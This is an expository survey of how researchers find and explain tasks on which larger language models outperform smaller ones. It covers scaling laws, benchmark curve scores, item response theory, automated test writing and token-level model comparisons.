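# Tasks That Separate Larger and Smaller Language Models, and What They Reveal About Mechanisms

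## What it means for a task to separate larger from smaller models

A task separates larger from smaller language models if their performance differs decisively when they are tested in the same way. Copying is a simple example. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a sequence of numbers followed by the same sequence without its last entry, and checked whether each model's top guess was the missing entry. The models came from Pythia, an openly released set, and ranged across five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each size had ten separately trained copies. All the copies with 160 million or 410 million parameters solved the task. At the smaller sizes, some copies solved it and others still had not by the end of training.

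All of these models trained on the same collection of text, and copying cannot require hundreds of millions of parameters, since some of the small models manage it. This leaves open what the successful models contain that the others lack, and why larger models are more likely to acquire it. It is also unclear how much of the difference between larger and smaller models reflects their ability to copy, since a different sequence, more lenient scoring or a longer training run might shrink it.

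### Models, training and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Software splits text into tokens, such as common words, pieces of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks, before the model processes it. A model's size, or scale, is its number of parameters. Some writers, including Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, also count the amount of computation and training data as part of scale, and these can vary separately from the parameter count.

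Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the token that actually comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The error is measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.1 gives 2.3, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of test items the model gets right. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.3 while some wrong answer stays at 0.4, the loss on that item falls from 4.6 to 1.2, but the accuracy stays the same.

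Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training on 300 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 operations for a model with 410 million parameters and about 2.5 × 10^19 for one with 14 million. A larger model trained on the same text therefore always uses more compute.

A model family is a group of models of several sizes that share a recipe and training data. Pythia appears most often in this field. It has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English documents of about 300 billion tokens. A seed is the random number that sets a training run's starting parameters and, often, the order of the training text. The original Pythia had one run per size. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine more for each of the five smallest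 sizes, with 154 checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, per run. Researchers can use these runs to measure how much models differ when only the seed changes.

### The scaling law

Average loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, proposed the formula that most later work has used:

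L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is not fully predictable. The paper equates L0 with the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with ideal training. B/D^b is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The five constants come from fitting the curve to the final losses of many training runs.

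The constants in the original paper were unreliable. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data from the published plots and found that the published curve fitted it badly. Their own fit gives L0 = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the floor contributes 1.817, the size term 0.796 and the data term 0.132, for a loss of 2.745. With a billion parameters and the same text, the size term drops to 0.357 and the loss to 2.306. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the actual next token rises from about 6 to about 10 per cent. Every further tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the size term by about 0.45.

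These figures hold for one dataset and one tokenizer, and the form of the law is somewhat uncertain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) mentions many other formulas in use. The floor is especially uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival law, Farseer, whose fitted floor on the same data is close to zero.

### Why a smooth average allows large gaps

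The law describes the average loss over all the tokens in a large body of text, and any one task makes up a tiny share of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires a certain skill, and that acquiring the skill raises the probability a model gives the right token from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045, too little to notice on a plot. The difference of 0.44 between the two models in the example above could consist of nearly ten thousand such changes, each on a different task.

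If many skills arrive at different model sizes, or at different points in training, the small steps add up to a loss curve that looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues proposed this idea as the quantization model of neural scaling, and Baherwani and colleagues regard their own results as support for it. The average loss could also fall because predictions improve slightly everywhere. A smooth curve fits both explanations, and is possible even if a few tasks get worse with size, so the curve alone does not show which tasks separate two models, or whether any do.

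Separating tasks are a wider class than emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, as when GPT-3 models stayed near zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. A task can also separate models without such a jump. The smaller model may do fairly well, as long as the larger one does decisively better, and the gap may grow gradually with model size.

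### Inside a transformer

Explaining a gap by what happens inside the models requires names for their parts. Nearly all these models are transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual vocabulary. It surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has its own parameters and consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. A larger model usually has more layers, longer vectors and more heads.

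The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Attention heads and MLPs take their input from it and add their output back to it, so its value after any layer is the initial token vector plus the outputs of all components so far. Researchers can therefore break a prediction down into the contributions of single components.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one over the positions up to that point, then uses them to add a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. These weights form the head's attention pattern, which can be easy to read. For example, some heads put nearly all their weight on the previous token.

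An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. Researchers have linked MLPs to recalling facts and to transforming information that attention heads have brought in from other positions.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out a task. In the standard example, one attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and a head in a later layer uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can find one real causal route to a behaviour and miss others that run alongside it.

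Activation patching tests whether a component matters. The experimenter replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run, or from another model, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and checks the output. For the copying task, Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could copy and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This raised the probability of the right answer.

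A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some fact about the input from a weighted sum of the entries in a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the vectors contain the fact in an easily readable form. The model may not use that fact, and testing whether it does requires an intervention such as patching.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a dense internal vector using a few active features out of a very large number, then rebuilds the vector from those few. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise.

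### What the contrasts are for

The most direct use of such a task is to find mechanisms that only larger models have. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe on the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters could recover a binding (which item the prompt had tied to which) on 95 per cent of the trials where the model answered wrongly, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. In the model with 410 million parameters, the probe stayed near chance. Comparing the models' scores would not have revealed this difference, because both make mistakes on the task.

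Comparing model sizes also helps researchers judge whether findings on small models hold for large ones. Small models are much easier to analyze, and researchers do a good deal of their detailed work on them. The evidence so far is mixed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked the attention heads that appear to help with ambiguous words in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters, and found that they developed similarly in both. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) started with a head-by-head account of three Pythia sizes and found the same broad order of events in other sizes and in two GPT-2 models, but these checks did not test whether the same heads were responsible.

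Other comparisons suggest that findings from the smallest models may not carry over to larger ones. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared attention heads across seeds and model sizes. The 14-million-parameter runs closely resembled one another but differed considerably from the larger models, so a result can hold for every seed at the smallest size and still fail at the next. A small model may also perform a task too poorly for its circuit to be informative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined a single task in five sizes of Pythia. Four scored at least 92.9 per cent, while the 70-million-parameter model scored between 30 and 67 per cent and differed from the others on several circuit measures.

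The most ambitious use of these tasks is forecasting. If researchers knew why certain tasks separate existing models, they might be able to predict which abilities the next size will bring. The scaling law gives limited help, partly because it predicts average loss rather than performance on particular tasks. Its predictions of that average are also less certain than a single fitted curve suggests. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

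### Five rival explanations of a gap

A difference in score between a larger and a smaller model can arise in at least five ways, and more than one may contribute to the same difference.

- Scoring: the rule that turns outputs into a score may create or exaggerate the gap. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady improvement among the smaller models.
- Test format: a test makes task demands, which are whatever it requires besides the ability that it is meant to measure, such as following an answer format. These can weigh more heavily on small models. Wei and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters, so the choice of prompt can itself widen a gap.
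- Chance: two single runs may differ because of their seeds, and a researcher who searches thousands of tasks for the largest gap will find some that luck has inflated.
- Training differences: the models may differ in more than size. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher, which has four times as many parameters but saw far less text. Differences exist within families too. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that the peak learning rate in Pythia (the largest step size in training) is five times higher for the smallest models than for the one with 1.4 billion parameters. The billion-parameter model also used a different number format in training and has fewer layers than the next size down.
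- Size itself: the smaller model may be unable to learn the task from the same mixture of data, however long it trains.

The argument that size itself matters rests partly on the scaling law. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loss that a smaller model could remove by training on more data from loss that only a larger model can remove. In the worked example above, unlimited text would lower the 100-million-parameter model's loss only to 2.613, while the billion-parameter model reaches 2.306 with 300 billion tokens. If the formula holds that far, the smaller model can never learn some of what the larger one has learned. Huang and colleagues concede that power laws need not hold in the limit, and they treat the argument as a motivation for experiments. The argument also concerns only the average loss, so it cannot show whether copying, or any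 other particular task, is among the things the smaller model can never learn.

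## Searching benchmarks for tasks with a sharp gain

The easiest way to find tasks that separate larger and smaller models is to search existing test results. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, and researchers have run the popular ones on models of many sizes. They can plot the score on one task against model size, which gives a scaling curve, and look for curves that rise sharply.

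### Reading the curves by eye

In the best-known search, from 2022, Wei and colleagues reviewed published results on OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a few other models. They counted a task as emergent if models scored near random guessing up to a certain size and well above it at larger sizes. For BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of 210 tasks, two co-authors sorted the curves by hand. They set no numerical cutoff for "near random" because choosing one would have been just as subjective, and they labelled a task emergent only when both were confident. Other tasks improved smoothly or stayed flat, and 40 fitted no category, some because they had too few questions to give a stable score.

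No type of task in the sorting was reliably emergent. Tasks tagged with analogical reasoning, truthfulness or emotional understanding were among the most likely to be emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics ranked low, although some of the first examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. Most tags covered fewer than twenty tasks, so these rankings are uncertain. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the step up to the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models helped most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, had reported a similar pattern on BIG-bench, where size helped a lot with recalling facts and very little with mathematics or problems that take several steps.

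Jason Wei, the paper's first author, later collected the known cases on his website as *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The list has 67 tasks from BIG-bench and 51 subjects from MMLU. Seven entries are single tasks from other papers, such as adding three-digit numbers, and the remaining twelve are ways of prompting or training a model that help only above a certain size. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe the 2022 definition as the most used in the academic literature and refer readers to Wei's list.

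The list has serious problems as a guide to which tasks separate models by size. The models were far apart in size. GPT-3 went from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters with nothing between, and PaLM had only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion). A score that climbs steadily from 13 to 175 billion looks like a jump if nobody tested a model in between.

Many entries also compare models that differ in both size and training. Of the 51 MMLU subjects, 44 are listed because the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla did well on them and the 7-billion one did not. Wei and colleagues report that the smaller model was trained on 199 billion tokens and the larger on 1.34 trillion, so the larger had nearly seven times as much text as well as ten times the parameters. Three BIG-bench tasks are listed as emerging in the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, the smallest of its family, so the models that failed them must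 have come from other families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks that both LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion failed, so something other than the number of parameters must explain that difference.

Flat curves can mislead too. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM, which lacked the architectural changes they had suggested, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

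The list is therefore best read as a record of what people noticed in the models of 2020 to 2022. It also contains almost nothing about causes. Berti and colleagues point out that nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities for an internal mechanism that would explain them.

### Scores for the shape of a curve

The BIG-bench project itself used formulas instead of judging by eye. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate its two scores, called linearity and breakthroughness. Put the models in order of size and call their scores y1, y2 and so on. The steps are the differences between neighbouring scores. Then:

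linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Here I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest. A task that gets worse with size therefore has negative values. The two formulas differ only in that linearity uses the mean of the squares and breakthroughness uses the median. A single large step raises the mean, which lowers linearity, but it barely affects the median, so breakthroughness stays high.

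Suppose four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70, and I is 85. The median of the squared steps is 100, and its square root is 10, so breakthroughness is 85/10, or 8.5. The mean of the squared steps is 1,675, and its square root is about 41, so linearity is 85/41, or about 2.1. If the scores had climbed evenly from 5 to 90, every step would be about 28.3 and both measures would equal 3.

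| Scores at four sizes (per cent) | Total gain (points) | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 85 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 5, 33.3, 61.7, 90 | 85 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 25.0, 25.1, 25.2, 26.2 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

The last row shows the main weakness of both measures, which is that they ignore the size of the gain. They are ratios, so multiplying every step by the same number leaves them unchanged. All four models in that row are roughly guessing on a test with four answer choices, and the total gain is 1.2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25 per cent is about 1.4 points, so the whole gain could easily be noise. Yet this task has a higher breakthroughness than the one where scores rose from 5 to 90. Anyone who ranks thousands of tasks by breakthroughness will therefore find many near the top with no real improvement, unless they also require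 a minimum total gain.

The formulas also don't account for how far apart the models are in size, so a jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters counts the same as one between 1 and 2 billion. A family with only three models, like PaLM, has two steps, and the median of two numbers is their mean. The two measures are therefore always equal and cannot distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb. If the change in score is exactly zero for more than half of the steps, breakthroughness divides by zero.

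Classifying tasks by formula and by eye can also give different results. Berti and colleagues name figure-of-speech detection, modified arithmetic and a task about the periodic table as examples with high breakthroughness. Wei and colleagues list the first two as emergent but class the periodic table task as improving smoothly. The two groups may have based their judgments on different models. Zhao and colleagues found that the same task can produce a sharp or a smooth curve when only the seed changes, and some researchers argue that many sharp gains are artefacts of the scoring rule.

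### Looking at single questions

A scaling curve averages over all the questions in a task, and some of those questions may separate models much better than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates this for each question. In its most common form, the two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

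where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. Discrimination is how steeply the probability rises around that point.

A question separates two models when it discriminates well and its difficulty lies between their abilities. For example, if two models have abilities of −1 and 1, a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.3 is answered correctly 43 per cent of the time by the weaker model and 57 per cent by the stronger one. If the discrimination is 3, the figures are 5 and 95 per cent. If the discrimination is 3 but the difficulty is 4, both models fail practically every time.

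Researchers estimate all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) did this with 102 models from a public leaderboard and six benchmarks. It then used the fitted values to test six other models, including two Pythia models, at many points in their training. The program estimates a model's ability from its answers so far and picks the question that would be most informative at that level, as measured by a²P(1 − P). This measure is largest when the difficulty matches the ability, so a model that answers correctly gets a harder question next, and one that fails gets an easier one.

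To test whether this measured anything real, they predicted each model's rank on a second benchmark meant to test the same ability. With ten random questions and ordinary accuracy, the predictions were off by 20.0 ranks on average. Scoring the random questions with item response theory reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the three errors were nearly equal, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 ranks. Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. This makes sense, because strong models are no more likely than weak ones to give a wrong answer that is marked as right.

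Discrimination varies a great deal within a benchmark. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treated safe responses as correct answers and found that discrimination varied about tenfold among the questions in each of eight benchmarks. Much of a benchmark's ability to separate models may therefore depend on a minority of its questions. Discrimination also varies between subjects. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the MMLU subjects with the highest average discrimination were high school government and politics, "miscellaneous", and high school psychology. The lowest were college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics. Wei's list of emergent MMLU subjects includes all of the top three and none of the bottom three. Because the two methods used different models and definitions, their agreement is some evidence that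 both detect a real property of the subjects. That property may change, since a subject that nearly every model fails cannot separate them until some models start to succeed.

Item response theory has some drawbacks for finding tasks that separate models by size. It ranks models by ability, which can come from better data or further training as easily as from more parameters. Hofmann and colleagues also require discrimination to be positive, so their method can't properly represent a question that larger models get wrong more often. A good fit also needs many models, but a single family has perhaps five or ten sizes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that tests of language models usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and it adds prior assumptions to stabilize the estimates. It also checks whether the 25 questions with the highest discrimination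 in one fit still have high discrimination in a second fit.

Such checks matter because discrimination is hard to estimate reliably. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to translated versions of two benchmarks, using over 100 language models and 11 languages. Difficulty was the most stable across languages and discrimination the least, so a question that separates models in English may not do so in translation.

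### Letting a language model write the test

Existing benchmarks contain only what somebody thought to ask. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, automated the writing of new tests. The user supplies a broad domain such as history, a set of models to compare, their results on earlier tests, and a rule for which topics matter (for some domains, a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views). One language model, GPT-4 in their experiments, writes the questions. Another, the candidate, answers them during the search. Each round works as follows:

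1. The writer proposes five topics, after seeing all the earlier topics and how well the candidate did on them. Its instructions ask for topics on which models will score badly.
2. The program drops topics that fail the importance rule.
3. The writer produces 50 questions with answers for each remaining topic. It has help that the candidate lacks, such as Wikipedia articles for history or Python code for mathematics, so it can write questions that it could not answer unaided.
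4. The candidate answers the questions, and its accuracy goes into the record for the next round.

After eight rounds the program tests all the models on every topic and picks the one with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Novelty is high when the models rank differently than their earlier results would predict. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. If four models score 40, 50, 60 and 90 per cent, the mean is 60 and the distances are 20, 10, 0 and 30, so the separation is 15 points. The writer then produces a larger set of questions on the selected topic. A complete run cost about $15.

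The method was much better at finding hard and surprising topics than at separating models. Li and colleagues report that separation was one percentage point higher on average than with human-written tests. In their detailed results, it rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points in history, economics, science and multilingual questions, but fell from 17.8 to 12.2 points in mathematics. The design probably explains some of this. The search steers only towards topics that are difficult for the candidate model, because measuring separation would mean running every model in every round. The program considers separation only at the end, when it chooses among the topics it has already found. Difficulty can also reduce separation, because the scores are close together if all the models fail.

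AutoBencher's separation measure also takes no account of model size. It has the same value whether the largest or the smallest model scores 90 per cent, and the models in the experiments came from many families. For example, Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on the human-written economics tests but sixteenth on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism (the system of mass production named after Henry Ford), while OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to second. These changes probably reflect the two models' training data. Finding tasks that depend on size would require replacing the separation term with the score gap between a large and a small model of the same family, computed in every round.

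Later work has kept parts of this approach. *ArenaBencher* (2025) rewrites the questions of an existing benchmark instead of starting from topics. It uses the best rewrites as examples for the next round and judges the result partly by AutoBencher's separation measure. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026), several language models designed tests and a panel of models answered them. Models that were better at answering were only somewhat better at designing (a correlation of 0.37). Tests with more invalid questions had lower discrimination (a correlation of −0.62), which fits what Hofmann and colleagues found about mislabelled questions. Human checkers found errors in about 5 per cent of AutoBencher's generated questions, so a question-writing model with a higher error rate could hide real gaps.

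### A distinct ability or general strength?

If a search finds a task on which a large model succeeds and a small one fails, the large model might have a specific ability that the small one lacks. It might also just be better at everything, and the task's difficulty happens to fall between the two models' abilities. The two-parameter model assumes the second explanation, because it gives each language model a single level of ability, and a higher level makes a correct answer more likely on every question.

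Burnell, Hao and colleagues examined this with factor analysis in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Factor analysis treats each model's score on a task as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus a remainder specific to that task, and fits the factors and weights to the correlations between tasks. They applied it to the scores of 29 models, with 0.4 to 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. Most of the tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56, as one would expect if general strength were important. But three factors described the data better than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (next-token prediction) and reasoning, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores.

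All three factors increased with the logarithm of model size, with correlations of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. A gap between a large and a small model could therefore reflect any of them. The factors were also correlated with each other, except that the correlation between reasoning and language modelling was weak (0.22) and could have been zero.

That weak link is less impressive than it looks, because some of the models had been instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow instructions. These models were better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Instruction tuning alone would therefore push the two factors apart, and the different-sized models in a family like Pythia do not differ in this way. The sample is also very small for factor analysis, and it includes several versions of the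 same models. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.9. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, grouped most of the tasks in the same way. The study supports the idea that there is more than one ability, but it is weak evidence that there are exactly three.

Newer work indirectly supports this. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted one ability to all six of their benchmarks than when they fitted a separate ability to each, but adding more abilities within a benchmark did not help. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to part of a very hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam, and the estimated abilities ranked models much as plain accuracy did (a correlation of 0.857). So a single ability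 captures much of how models differ within one test. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that models also differ systematically in which questions they do better on. It places models and questions on a map and lets the distance between a model and a question affect the chance of a correct answer, so two models with the same overall ability can succeed on different questions.

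Correlations between tasks within a single model family can't show whether a task depends on something more specific than model size. Any two tasks that improve with size will be correlated, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age. A better test is to compare models of roughly equal general strength and see whether they still differ on the task. For example, even among Pythia models of the same small size, only some learned the copying task, so success depended on something more specific than size.

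## Searching ordinary text for what larger models predict better

Ordinary text offers far more test cases than benchmarks do, because a model's prediction of each token can be checked against the actual token. Researchers can run two models over millions of words and look for where the larger one predicts better, without deciding in advance which abilities matter.

### Comparing two models token by token

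Both models process the same text, and a program records the probability each model gave to each actual next token. For each token, the program subtracts the smaller model's log probability from the larger model's. A positive difference means the larger model predicted the token better, and the average difference is the gap in loss between the models. The program sorts the tokens by this difference, and the researcher reads the tokens at both ends of the list.

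This table shows invented probabilities for words in the sentence "Mara flew to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso." It omits punctuation and counts each word as one token.

| Word | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.69 |
| flew | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| to | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Ouagadougou | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 1.10 |
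| the | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| capital | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Burkina | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.81 |
| Faso | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

"Burkina" accounts for more than half of the total difference of 6.89, which suggests that only the larger model connects the city with its country. "Faso" has almost no gap because it is easy to predict after "Burkina". The ranking also depends on the measure. Differences in log probability reflect ratios, so "Ouagadougou" ranks second with a threefold increase, even though both models assign it a probability near zero. With plain probabilities, "capital" would rank second with a gain of 0.3.

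Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, which may split "Ouagadougou" into different numbers of pieces. The usual solution is to compare whole words by multiplying the probabilities of their pieces. This favours long words, because a model that gives each of four pieces twice the probability gives the whole word sixteen times the probability. Models within a family normally share a tokenizer, so they can be compared directly.

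A large gap may also come from memorisation. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, cite evidence that larger GPT-Neo models reproduce more of their training text word for word. If the sentence about Mara came from a web page in the training data, the larger model might have memorised the page without learning anything general about capitals. Testing on text written after the models were trained reduces this risk.

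Finally, some tokens are practically unpredictable. The text before "Mara" gives no clue to that name, so a twofold difference there probably means very little. Across millions of words, many such differences will be large by chance, and comparisons of BERT models (an earlier kind of language model) on single examples have had the same problem. Because a single token is weak evidence, researchers look for groups of similar tokens on which one model is consistently better. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by the parameter changes they cause in training, but a group can also consist of words with similar meanings and contexts.

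### BehaviorBox

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates the search for such groups, using about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, code, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles. For each word, the program builds a vector of 770 numbers. Of these, 768 come from Longformer, a separate language model designed for long documents, and represent the word and its context. The other two are the probabilities that the two models being compared gave the word.

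A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these vectors from a few active features. Its training minimises the error over all 770 numbers, so it could reach a low error while ignoring the two probabilities. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scale these up until they make up 70 per cent of the vector's magnitude. In a trial on less text, raising the weight to 90 per cent left 60.5 per cent of the features permanently inactive, compared with 4.5 per cent at the chosen setting. High weights also tended to produce groups of words with little in common except a large gap.

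The autoencoder has 3,000 features, with values

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the word's vector, W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In each batch of 128 words the program keeps only the 6,400 largest values, an average of 50 per word. It then collects up to 50 words that activate each feature most strongly, and discards features with fewer than ten.

Most features are unrelated to any difference between the models. The program keeps a feature only if the median gap for its words is above 0.1 in probability or 1 in log probability, a factor of about 2.7. The second threshold catches rare words, whose probabilities are too small to differ by 0.1. In the invented example, "capital" would pass only the first threshold and "Ouagadougou" only the second. Tjuatja and Neubig first tested whether the mean gap was statistically significant, but this let through features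 on which neither model was consistently better.

The last step is labelling. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives up to 20 of the words in context, decides whether they form a coherent group, and describes it. It then checks the description in a second pass. Finally, Tjuatja and Neubig correct labels by hand and remove words that do not fit.

They compared the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The larger model's loss per word was lower by about 0.12 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for OLMo 2. In each family the search ended with 13 features, some of them near-duplicates. Eight favoured the larger model and five favoured the smaller. The table shows some of these features. "Consistency" is the share of words on which the gap went in the same direction as the median.

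| Family | Better model | Words | Median gap in probability | Median gap in log probability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13B | Casual dialogue and vernacular in literature | 0.197 | 1.775 | 75% |
| Llama 2 | 13B | Whitespace in book formatting | 0.556 | 2.042 | 91% |
| Llama 2 | 7B | Tabs after another tab in narrative text | 0.999 | 9.27 | 100% |
| OLMo 2 | 13B | Old or phonetic spellings ("wood" for "would") | 0.032 | 1.554 | 100% |
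| OLMo 2 | 13B | Double commas in church registers | 0.627 | 2.082 | 100% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | Notes in HTML files about an original illustration | 0.944 | 3.653 | 100% |

Both larger models were better at vernacular speech and unusual spellings. These are rare in most text, which fits the idea that extra parameters help most with uncommon patterns. But the gaps for formatting are often larger, and some favour the smaller model. On repeated tabs, the smaller Llama model gave the right answer a probability close to 1, while the larger one typically gave it about a ten-thousandth of that. A 13-billion-parameter model surely has enough capacity to learn about tabs, so an accident of training seems a likelier cause than size. Tjuatja and Neubig also found the most features when they compared Llama 2 with OLMo 2 at the same size, although the two models' average losses were nearly equal. Differences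 in training can evidently affect such a search more than nearly doubling the number of parameters.

Some of the features are fragile. Five of the 13 Llama features no longer met either threshold after words that did not fit the labels were removed. Tjuatja and Neubig also report that autoencoders trained with different seeds found partly different features.

A bigger problem is that each group comes from the words that trained the autoencoder. The program uses the gap to help form the group and then measures the gap on the same words, so the medians are probably too high. The one follow-up on other text compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 at 13 billion parameters. Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings that the features suggested one model would produce more often, such as tabs and commas, and counted them in 500 texts generated by each model. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant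 in the expected direction. This supports the method in general, but the contrasts between 7 and 13 billion parameters have not been tested on new text. A direct test would apply the trained autoencoder to new documents and measure whether the larger model still does better on, for example, the words in the vernacular group.

### Rare words and human reading times

Stronger evidence about rare words comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. People read predictable words faster than surprising ones. Researchers measure predictability by surprisal, the negative log probability a language model gives a word, which is also the model's loss on that word. They predict reading times from simple properties such as word length, then add surprisal and check how much the predictions improve.

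Oh and Schuler tested how well 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, fit human reading times. In one dataset, 181 people pressed a button to move through ten stories word by word. In the other, an eye tracker recorded ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fit the reading times best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size.

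Names, other nouns and adjectives were most responsible. The largest models typically gave these words at least 2 bits less surprisal than the smallest ones did, making them at least four times as probable. For example, "Presley" is easy for a language model to predict after "Elvis", but people take longer to read names than common nouns. The reading times predicted from large models' surprisal were therefore too short.

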